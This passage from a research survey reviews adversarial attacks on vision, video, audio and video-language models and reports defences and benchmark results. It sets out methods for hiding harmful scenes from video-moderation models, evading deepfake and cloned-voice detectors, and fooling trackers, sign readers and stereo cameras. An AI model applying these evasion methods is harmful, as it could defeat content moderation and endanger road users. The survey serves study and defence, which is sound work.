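They also produced the flicker with a colour-changing light bulb while a person acted in front of a camera. In one example, I3D's prediction changed from "ironing" to "drawing" after a delay, because the altered light first had to fill the model's 90-frame buffer. The universal version was visible to people in the room. The demonstrations covered only selected scenes, with no overall success rate, so they show that the attack can work through a camera but not how often it does.

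### Attacks that only query the model

Estimating a gradient from a model's answers is harder for video because there are so many more values to test. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, reduced the problem by borrowing a rough perturbation from an ordinary image network:

1. Attack each frame on a public image network, and keep only the sign of each change.
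2. Divide the resulting pattern into patches.
3. Query the video model with randomly reweighted patches to estimate how much each patch helps or hurts.
4. Multiply each patch by its estimated weight and take one step of projected gradient descent.

Jiang and colleagues estimate one number per patch instead of one per pixel value. Their targeted attack starts from a video that already has the desired label and works towards the original, much as the Boundary Attack does with pictures. Using only the top label and its probability, they succeeded on more than 93% of videos with an average of 34,000 to 84,000 queries, which would cost $34 to $84 per video at a tenth of a cent per query.

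Later attacks save effort by altering less of the video. The attack in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) ranks the frames by importance and searches for a small set of key frames. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) describes other attacks that find the most important pixels using reinforcement learning or tools that explain a network's decisions.

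### Confusing an object tracker

Self-driving cars and surveillance systems also need to follow each object from frame to frame. In most systems, a detector first draws a box around every object. A tracker then predicts where each known object should be, based on its earlier position and speed, and matches these predictions to the new boxes. Each object keeps the same identity number as long as the matches continue.

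This process tolerates many detection errors. In a common configuration at 30 frames per second, the tracker deletes an object only after 60 frames without a match and adds a new one only after six frames with detections. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) calculated that an attack that only hides an object from the detector needs a success rate of at least 98% per frame. Even that may be too low, because if errors were independent between frames, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be 0.98⁶⁰, about 30%.

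Jia and colleagues developed tracker hijacking, which attacks a tracker's prediction of where a car will be. An adversarial patch removes the box around the car for one or more frames and creates a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the false box to the car and calculates a false sideways speed. When the real box returns, it may be too far from the predicted position to match. The tracker can then keep following a phantom car for two seconds and fail to track the real one for a fifth of a second.

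On 20 driving clips, the attack needed to alter two to three consecutive frames on average. With three frames altered, it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks on detection alone succeeded at most 25% of the time. The experiment measured tracking errors, not collisions. A phantom car that seems to swerve into the lane for two seconds could plausibly cause an emergency stop, but missing the car ahead for a fifth of a second would less plausibly cause a crash.

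Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, note that the hijacking attack had worked only on digital files with a single tracked object. Their attack changes how the attacker moves, without altering the image. A person under surveillance walks close to a bystander and abruptly speeds up or slows down. Because the tracker's predictions are based on steady movement, the position it predicts for the attacker may land on the bystander, who then receives the attacker's identity number and is tracked in the attacker's place.

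The attack succeeded in 100% of simulated trials when the attacker had full knowledge of the tracker, which was called SORT. Paths computed for SORT also worked against five other trackers, up to 93% of the time. People can't follow a computed path exactly, so Wang and colleagues derived two simpler manoeuvres, which worked up to 45% of the time in real trials. A defence that removes perturbations from pictures would not stop this attack, because the footage is genuine and contains no perturbations.

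### Models that answer questions about video

Video-language models take a clip and a question and produce a text answer. Wen and colleagues list two early attacks on them: FMM-Attack, which requires full access to the model, and I2V-MLLM, which does not.

In *CAVALRY-V*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a generator network to produce the perturbation directly, which avoids a separate optimisation for every video. The network processes up to 300 frames at once. They trained it against a small open model and tested the altered videos on larger models, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

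The effect on commercial models was small. On a test of video understanding, the score of GPT-4.1 mini fell by 10%, from 1.88 to 1.70, and that of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 13%, from 1.59 to 1.39. The headline figure of a 22.8% improvement is relative to the damage done by the best rival attack. On GPT-4.1 mini, for example, the rival lowered the score by 0.17 and the new attack by 0.18. In one case, the attack made a model mistake a Mercedes for a Fiat, but the model still answered correctly when it could rely on general knowledge. OpenAI and Google have since released several newer generations of models, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

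Attackers can also waste a model's computing time. *VidDoS* (2026) describes a universal attack that makes video-language models produce very long replies. Video-LLaVA's replies grew from about 31 tokens to 463, roughly 15 times as many, although the paper reports a ratio of 17.9. Similar attacks designed for still images had almost no effect, which the paper attributes to how video models combine information across frames. A limit on reply length would cap the damage, and another model in the test reached its limit of 512 tokens.

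Some newer attacks don't need a perturbation, because a video-language model usually processes only a sample of the frames. Suppose it takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute video, including the first and last. The sampled frames are 40 seconds apart, so a five-second violent scene inserted at random has a 12.5% chance of appearing in the sample. An attacker who knows the sampling times can reduce that chance to zero by placing the scene between two sampled frames.

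Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, call this omission. They distinguish it from suppression, in which every sampled frame contains the harmful content, for example as a small inset or a transparent overlay, but the model loses it when compressing the frames into tokens. They tested five attacks of these two kinds on five open models, with eleven methods for cleaning the sampled frames. In the large majority of combinations, the models detected less than 10% of the harmful content, and often none. The models detected pornography far more often than violence or crime, which can be harder to recognise without seeing how a scene develops.

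This is a more practical threat to a video-moderation service than a computed perturbation, because the uploader needs no surrogate model or gradients, only a rough idea of how the service samples frames. But the experiment covered open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and a commercial service may sample more densely or use other checks.

### Making fake pictures and videos pass as real

A synthetic-media detector is usually a classifier with two labels, real and fake. A forger makes the file directly, so the attack doesn't have to survive being recorded by a camera.

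Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, attacked a detector that was trained on images from one generator but could also recognise images from most others. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random fake image a higher fake score than a random real one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

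| Attack on the fake pictures | Access to the detector | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.95 |
| Change the lowest bit of pixels | Full | 0.0005 |
| Add a pattern covering 1% of the picture | Full | 0.08 |
| Add one fixed noise pattern to the generator's input | Full | 0.17 |
| Transfer from a surrogate detector | None | 0.22 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector usually scored the altered fakes as more genuine than real photographs. Reversing its labels wouldn't fix this, because it would then misclassify real pictures and unaltered fakes. As with Clarifai's labelling service, keeping the detector's details secret gave it only limited protection. The test used an older type of generator, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how current detectors would perform.

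Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Deepfakes*, attacked detectors of videos with manipulated faces. The detectors cropped the face from each frame and classified the frames one by one. The attack altered each face and then reassembled the video. It could make detectors label fake videos as real both with full access to the detector and by estimating the gradient from its scores.

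Platforms compress uploaded files, which discards fine detail and can remove a small perturbation. A change confined to the lowest bit of each pixel is especially easy to lose. To counter this, Hussain and Neekhara's team applied random blur, noise, shifts and resizing during the attack, and they report that the resulting perturbations survived common image and video compression. Qin and colleagues took a similar approach to audio, training their attacks on simulated rooms.

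Compression can also help the forger, because it removes traces that detectors use. In *FaceForensics++* (2019), Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues found that their best detector's accuracy fell from 99.3% on uncompressed videos to 81.0% on heavily compressed ones, without any adversarial attack. A platform therefore can't rely on compression as a defence, even when it destroys an adversarial perturbation.

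### Cloned voices

Detectors of cloned speech face a similar attack. *Malafide* (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, 2023) passes cloned speech through one fixed filter, which adds weighted, delayed copies of the sound to itself, as an echo does. The attacker optimises only a few weights for each cloning method and can then use the filter on recordings of any length. The filters made detection errors about ten times as frequent, even when the attacker had no access to the detector. Detectors with self-supervised pretraining resisted better, although Olivier and colleagues had found that such pretraining made speech recognisers easier to attack.

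ASVspoof 5, part of a series of public challenges for detectors of cloned speech, was the first in the series to include adversarial attacks. The organisers collected speech from many more speakers than before and had contributors test their fakes against surrogate detectors (Wang, Delgado et al., 2024). Some of the fakes also went through Malafide filters.

The results are usually given as an equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of fakes it accepts equals the share of real recordings it rejects. The two baseline detectors had rates of about 29% and 36%, and the best entry allowed to use outside training data had a rate of about 2.6%. These averages combine ordinary cloned speech with adversarially filtered speech, so a low overall rate can hide a weakness to the filters. In a later overview of the entries from 53 teams, the organisers reported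 that performance worsened under adversarial attacks and under compression by neural networks.

### Failure without an attack

A detector can also miss a fake that nobody altered to evade it, because the fake differs from the detector's training data. Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) measured this with *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a collection of media that circulated online in 2024. It contains about 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites in 52 languages.

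Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A 50% fall from an AUC near 1 leaves a detector close to guessing. Some people who posted these fakes may have tried to evade detection, but the test didn't require it, and new generators, languages and editing methods are enough to explain much of the drop.

Carlini and Farid's figures show what a forger can achieve by attacking a particular detector, while *Deepfake-Eval-2024* shows how often detectors may fail without such an attack. Training on recent fakes should help detectors with unfamiliar material, but it doesn't remove the gradients that an attacker can follow. Chandra and colleagues found that further training on part of their collection improved the open-source detectors. Commercial detectors also did better than the original open-source ones, but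 neither group matched the accuracy of human forensic analysts.

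## Physical trials against cameras

An attacker who prints a pattern and puts it in front of a camera controls only the print. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list several reasons why a perturbation that works in a file can fail on a road sign:

- The distance and angle between the camera and the sign change as the car moves, and so does the light.
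- Attacks on files usually alter the background too, but nobody can repaint the sky behind a sign.
- A camera may not register very small changes.
- Printers can't produce every colour, and they reproduce others inaccurately.

Distance alone greatly weakens physical attacks, because any pattern that depends on fine detail disappears from the image long before the object carrying it does. For a camera that records 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, a stop sign 76 cm wide covers about 830 pixels at 5 feet, 104 at 40 feet and 17 at 250 feet.

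Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio showed in 2016 that some perturbations survive printing. They photographed printed adversarial examples with a phone, and software used markers on the page to straighten and crop each photograph to match the original file, which removed most of the variation that a moving camera would add. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues reported in 2017 that such attacks were hard to carry out under realistic changes of view, but other teams soon built attacks that withstood those changes.

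### Averaging over simulated views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation, which most later physical attacks use in some form. Instead of attacking one picture, the attacker minimises the average loss over many simulated views of it:

minimise the average over views v of [ L(v(x + δ), t) + λ · d(v(x + δ), v(x)) ].

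Each v is a random function that turns the picture into something a camera might record, for example by rotating it, darkening it and adding noise. L is the loss for the target label t, d measures how different the altered and original versions look in that view, and λ sets the weight of this difference. One round of the attack goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of random views.
2. Apply each view to the current altered picture and run the network on the results.
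3. Average the losses, and compute the gradient back through the views to the picture.
4. Change the picture slightly in the direction that lowers the average, clip it to valid colours, and draw new views.

Suppose there are three views. A pattern that gives the target label a probability of 90% in two of them and 1% in the third has an average loss of 1.61. A pattern that gives it 60% in all three has an average loss of 0.51, so minimizing the average loss favors the pattern that works moderately well in every view. Qin and colleagues later applied the same idea to sound by averaging over simulated rooms.

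For a solid object, the attacker alters the surface colouring and renders a 3D model of the object for each view. Every pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of pixels from the colouring plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views and, to save time, reused up to 80% of a batch in the next round.

Researchers 3D-printed a turtle designed to be labelled "rifle" and a baseball designed to be labelled "espresso". They designed both using simulated views that covered every rotation and brightness from half to double. The simulations also varied the strength of each colour by up to 30%, because the printer's colours differed from one print to the next. The researchers took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down. The Inception v3 network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs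 and a turtle in 2%. Many of its other labels for the turtle were close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster". It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59% and a baseball in 10%. It labelled unaltered prints correctly every time.

The physical trial used only two objects, but a larger simulation supports its result. Across 200 colourings of ten 3D models, the network gave the target label in 83.4% of views on average, although some colourings did much worse. The attack is robust only within the range of views that the attacker simulated, and a wider range generally requires a more visible perturbation.

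### Printable colours and spectacle frames

Athalye and colleagues treated printing errors as another random change. Sharif and colleagues had taken a different approach in 2016 by adding a penalty for colours that a printer can't produce. In the version that Eykholt and colleagues give, the non-printability score is

NPS = Σ (colours p in the pattern) Π (printable colours q) |p − q|.

For each colour in the pattern, the attacker multiplies together its distances from all the printable colours and adds the product to the penalty. The product is zero if the colour exactly matches a printable one. Suppose a printer can only produce greys of brightness 0.1 and 0.9. A grey of 0.8 adds 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and a grey of 0.5 adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the optimiser moves the pattern towards greys that the printer can reproduce. The attacker needs a list of the colours that the printer actually produces,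 which is less useful if the printer's output varies from one print to the next.

Sharif's team used this penalty to print patterned spectacle frames that made a face recogniser identify the wearer as someone else. They searched for one pattern that lowered the loss across a set of photographs of the wearer. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) note in *Adversarial Patch* that the attacker could choose whom to impersonate, but each pair of frames had to suit one attacker's face. The wearer also faced the camera directly, with little change in distance or light. Those are the conditions at a door with a face scanner, so the trial is better evidence about access control than about street cameras.

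### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues combined the averaging with the printing penalty and confined the changes to a few stickers:

minimise λ · ‖M · δ‖ₚ + NPS + the average over photographs i of L(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), t).

M is a mask that equals 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, and Tᵢ moves, shrinks and turns the stickers to fit photograph i. The researchers used real photographs of signs as well as simulated changes, because they thought simulation alone would miss some physical effects. To place the stickers, they first computed a perturbation for the whole sign, with a penalty that favours changing few pixels, and then put the mask where the perturbation was concentrated. They shaped some stickers like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

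The researchers attacked two sign classifiers they had built, one trained on US signs and one mainly on German signs. In the stationary tests, they photographed the sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. In the drive-by tests, they filmed it with a phone from a car that started about 250 feet away and drove at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the chosen speed limit instead of "stop".

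| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | US | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | US | 67% | – |
| Abstract black and white stickers | US | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The stationary figures come from only 15 photographs each. If the true success rate were 82%, a perfect score on 15 photographs would happen about 5% of the time. Some of the successes were narrow. At 5 feet and 15 degrees, the US classifier gave the stop sign with abstract stickers a 39% probability of being "speed limit 45" and a 30% probability of being "stop".

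A more serious limitation is that the researchers cut the sign out of each image by hand before classifying it, so that it matched the images they had used to compute the attack. When they used a partly random crop that kept most of the sign, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the German one.

A car's object detector has to find a sign in the whole scene, not in a cropped image. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the early adversarial stop signs did not fool the leading detectors of the time, but Eykholt's team soon extended their method to YOLO, a widely used detector. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of attacks on vehicle vision, also describe ShapeShifter, an attack that used expectation over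 transformation to make the Faster R-CNN detector consistently misclassify stop signs as other objects.

### Patches that work in any scene

An adversarial patch is a visible, confined pattern that the attacker can put next to an object instead of altering the object itself. Brown and colleagues computed one by solving

maximise the average over pictures x, positions l and transformations v of log P(t | A(p, x, l, v)).

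A rotates and resizes the patch p as v specifies, then pastes it over picture x at position l. There is no limit on how much the patch can change the pixels it covers. Because the average covers many different pictures, the patch can't depend on a particular background, and the attacker doesn't need to know in advance where it will be used.

Brown and colleagues tested a printed patch on a network called VGG16. The network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers placed the patch beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster of similar size worked much less well. The researchers explain that a classifier must give the whole picture one label, so it labels the most conspicuous item, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

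The demonstration attacked one of the five networks used to compute the patch. The patch also worked on a phone app whose model the researchers could not access, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. Since then, *PatchCleanser* (2021) and other work have produced defences with proofs of robustness against patches.

Brown and colleagues expected a detector to report a toaster alongside everything else. To hide a person, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, therefore attacked the YOLOv2 detector's objectness scores, which give the probability that a box contains any object. YOLOv2 divides a picture into a grid and proposes five boxes per cell, or 845 boxes for a picture of 416 by 416 pixels. The researchers pasted their patch onto photographs of many different people and minimised the highest objectness score, together with a printing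 penalty and a penalty for abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels.

| Patch pasted over each person | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Trained to lower the "person" score | 77.6% |
| Trained to lower both scores | 39.3% |
| Trained to lower objectness | 26.5% |

The detection rate without a patch is 100% because the researchers counted as people whatever the detector had found without one. The useful comparison is with a patch of random noise, since any square held in front of the body hides part of it, whatever its pattern.

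All these figures come from patches inserted digitally into images. Thys and colleagues also printed a patch of about 40 by 40 cm and filmed people holding it. They report that it worked quite well when held in the right position, but give no success rate. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. The trial shows that a patch can hide a cooperating person who holds it correctly from one detector, though it is often remembered as proof that a piece of cardboard makes people invisible to cameras in general.

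*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reports that later teams put patches on clothing. Gupta and Passerone describe patterns that also fool infrared cameras, and one team produced a shape that evades ordinary and infrared detectors at once.

### Shadows, flashes and projected images

Attacks that use only light leave no sticker on the sign for an inspector to find. The simplest attack in Gupta and Passerone's review used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which the classifier then read as 80 km/h. Another team caused errors with shadows. Retroreflective patches are inconspicuous by day but change the sign's appearance at night, when the car's headlights shine on them.

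GhostStripe exploits the fact that most digital cameras read an image one row of pixels at a time. If a camera takes 20 milliseconds to read all the rows and a lamp near the sign changes colour 500 times a second, the colour changes about ten times within a single image, so the sign appears in the image with coloured stripes across it. A person sees steady light because the eye can't follow changes that fast.

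In phantom attacks, the attacker shows a picture of a pedestrian, a vehicle or a speed-limit sign on an electronic display, and a car may brake or speed up in response. The detector is arguably working correctly, since it is designed to recognize these objects in images. Training it to resist perturbations would not help, but adding a second kind of sensor might. Other attacks alter the camera instead of the scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* describes a sticker with small dots that is placed on the camera, so one sticker can affect every object of the chosen kind.

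The review also covers attacks on the road surface. One uses patches that look like dirt to make a lane-keeping system steer left, and another uses road posters to make a detector register obstacles that aren't there. The variety of attacks is good evidence that cameras have many weak points. It is hard to infer how often an attack would succeed on an ordinary road, because each team chose its own objects, camera and model, and some tested only in a simulator or on a scale model.

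### Traffic-sign readers in cars on sale

Until recently, very few trials involved a product that people could buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed to have fooled a commercial car's sign reader consistently in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which was presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that these were four of five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

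Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph signs; one car could read both. The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign: RP2 (Eykholt's method adapted to detectors) and the later SIB and FTE. They computed each attack on two surrogate models, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. They tested each combination three times by driving past the sign at 5 mph on a car park roof on sunny afternoons.

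Only two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models. Both combinations hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. FTE had the highest transfer rate in the original papers, 89.8%, and had reportedly fooled a commercial car, but it failed in every run.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a design they call spatial memorisation. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign at the right moment. Because a car with this design needs to recognise a sign only once during the approach, a hiding attack has to work all the way to the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once.

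Suppose the approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in stretch i with probability fᵢ. The chances of success over the whole approach are then

- f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ for hiding a sign;
- 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ) for making a false one appear.

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of working in each of five stretches of video, a hiding attack, which must work in all five, succeeds 3.1% of the time. An appearing attack, which needs to work in only one, succeeds 96.9% of the time. Averaging over frames would give 50% for both.

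The researchers applied this method to printed stop signs that they filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The first two columns of figures are for the model used to compute the attack, and the last two are averages over six other models.

| Hiding attack | Per frame, own model | Whole approach, own model | Per frame, other models | Whole approach, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
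| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 worked almost perfectly on its own model beyond 20 metres, but it worked in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, which is enough to make the attack fail over the whole approach. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, makes the broader criticism that static benchmarks rarely capture how a perception error affects a vehicle's planning and control. In this case the car's memory corrects many of the errors, but in other systems a single error could grow.

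Memorisation can't fully explain the low success rate, however. One of the four cars did not memorise signs, yet all six attacks on it failed. The two successful attacks were against a car that did memorise them. A good part of the low success rate is probably due to attacks failing to transfer from the surrogate to an unfamiliar model. The formula also treats the stretches as independent. If the same light and print help or harm the attack throughout the approach, the true figure for hiding in the example above could be anywhere from 3% to 50%.

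The test's low speed is another limit, and it favours the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at a normal road speed of 30 mph. This gave the cars about six times as long to spot the sign, making it harder to hide. Three runs are also a small sample, since an attack with a 63% chance of success would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues reply that each run gives the car many chances to detect the sign, that the outcome never varied between runs, and that with many more runs the light would have changed too much for a fair comparison.

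They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the US in 2023. That figure is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, although the results come from only one model from each of four.

The study is still the best evidence on commercial cars, and it suggests that the older claims about hidden stop signs were much too strong. It is less reassuring about false signs, because the researchers tested only hiding attacks on the cars, and appearing attacks are much easier according to their formula. They estimate that SIB's appearing attack has a 64.2% success rate over a whole approach on models the attacker had no access to.

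### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

Some vehicles and robots judge distance with two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same position. The software finds matching points and measures the shift between them, called the disparity:

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / disparity.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.3 metres between the cameras, a disparity of 30 pixels means the object is 10 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a stripe in the left image matches its true partner at a disparity of 30 pixels, but it matches the neighbouring stripes at 20 and 40 pixels just as well. Those matches would put the object at 15 metres or 7.5 metres.

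The University of Florida news release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 22, 2026) reports that Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. A vehicle's perception system placed part of the car closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. According to the release, the weakness affected several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The team plans to present the study at the ACM CCS security conference in November.

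The release gives no success rates, distances or number of trials. Earlier work suggests that the details of the pattern matter. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that simply repeating a pattern inside a patch had almost no effect, with the model estimating 7.1 metres for a patch 7 metres away. The Florida team says a small pattern can be enough if it is well placed. These results are compatible if success depends on the spacing, position or matching method, but checking this requires the full paper.

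*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a physical test in which a ground robot drove up to printed patches and stopped 2 metres away, recording about 144 pairs of images per test. The robot had no separate depth sensor, so the researchers estimated the correct distances from the images. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a computed texture that covers a whole car and makes it blend into the background in the distance estimates. The researchers tested this on Baidu's Apollo driving software, which normally slows down and changes lanes for a car ahead. Testing that response is more relevant to driving than counting misread frames.

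Rampazzi's team also developed defences. They changed the conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. Manufacturers would have reason to make these changes even if nobody attacked their vehicles, because an ordinary fence can cause the same error.

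## Adversarial training and its benchmark results

The most common general defence is adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs. The trainer has to make new attacks throughout, because each one exploits the network's current weights and may stop working once those weights change. The goal is to find the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

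The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it uses the loss on the attacked picture. With the attack settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use for CIFAR-10, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 labelled pictures.
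2. Move each picture to a random point within a budget of 8/255.
3. Run ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) with a step size of 2/255, keeping the weights fixed.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, using the original labels.
5. Adjust the weights slightly to lower this loss, discard the attacked pictures and take the next batch.

PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the trained network is not guaranteed to resist a stronger attack. The extra steps also slow training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 30 seconds with adversarial training and 3 seconds with ordinary training of the same small network.

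### TRADES

Standard adversarial training never shows the network an unaltered picture. TRADES, a method from 2019, uses both versions and minimises

L(x, y) + β · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ).

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the original picture and p(x + δ) is the list for the attacked one. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two lists differ and is zero when they match. The attack chooses δ to make this difference as large as possible. The first term rewards the network for classifying the original correctly. The second term, which doesn't use the correct label, rewards it for giving both versions the same probabilities.

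Suppose there are two classes. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 90% on the original picture and 60% on the attacked one. Network B gives it 70% and 65%. With β = 1, A has a total loss of 0.33 and B has 0.36, so training favours A, which is more confident on original pictures. With β = 5, A's loss is 1.24 and B's is 0.38, so training favours B, whose prediction changes less under attack.

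A high β can lower clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested several values on a vision transformer, a network that splits a picture into patches and learns how they relate. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% with β = 3 and then fell slightly. Earlier work had found that 5 was best for WideResNets, the convolutional networks that most CIFAR-10 defences use.

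### Synthetic training pictures

Adversarially trained networks tend to memorise their training pictures. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a network's accuracy under PGD was 25 percentage points higher on its training pictures than on new ones. More pictures should help, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 for training, so researchers add millions made by diffusion models, a type of image generator.

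Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images and kept the other settings the same. With real images only, their transformer had a clean accuracy of 77.2% and a robust accuracy of 56.9% under 40 steps of PGD. With 90% synthetic images, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Training on synthetic images alone worked almost as well. Adding images improved both kinds of accuracy, whereas increasing β raises one and lowers the other.

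### RobustBench scores

RobustBench accepts only defences that have generally nonzero gradients and use no randomness or optimisation loop when classifying a picture. Croce and colleagues explain that defences that break these rules often just mask their gradients. The table shows selected CIFAR-10 results from RobustBench as of April 2026, at a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
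|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet | – | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Large WideResNet, no extra pictures | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Same design, 100 million synthetic pictures | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Same design, 50 million pictures from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

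The table exaggerates the effect of TRADES, because its network differed from that of Mądry and colleagues in more than the loss function. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same small network with each method, its robust accuracy was 49.0% with TRADES and 46.3% with standard adversarial training. The large WideResNet had also reached 65.87% in 2020 with additional real images, so the first synthetic images helped about as much as real ones.

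Progress on the RobustBench leaderboard has stalled. *VanillaBench*, which appeared in July 2026, reports that the newest model listed there dates from 2024. Research hasn't necessarily stopped, because the leaderboard includes only networks that teams submit. Wu and colleagues, for example, report 74.97% on CIFAR-10 for their largest transformer, which RobustBench doesn't list.

### Scores that fell under a further attack

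RobustBench tests every network with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks by Croce and Hein. It also accepts results from other attacks and ranks networks by their lowest known accuracy under attack.

| Defence | AutoAttack | After a further attack | Network it builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on an earlier WideResNet | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
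| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal values, which interferes with the gradient. The further attack therefore replaced this step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The attack on Stable Neural ODE computed perturbations on the underlying network and transferred them to the full model. k-Winners-Take-All, the defence by Xiao and colleagues, had already shown signs of gradient masking. Restarting Square Attack 30 times helped to cut its score by more than half.

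In the first three rows, the network's final score is lower with the addition than without it. These additions had seemed to raise the score by 1 to 5 percentage points, but the gain disappeared once someone designed an attack for them. A gain of a point or two in AutoAttack score from a new component is therefore weak evidence of progress unless its designers have also tried an adaptive attack.

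### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. The best entry on RobustBench has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy, again at 8/255. MeanSparse initially reached 44.78% robust accuracy with this network, but a further attack reduced that to 42.25%. Wu and colleagues report 44.07% robust accuracy and 82.45% clean accuracy for their transformer.

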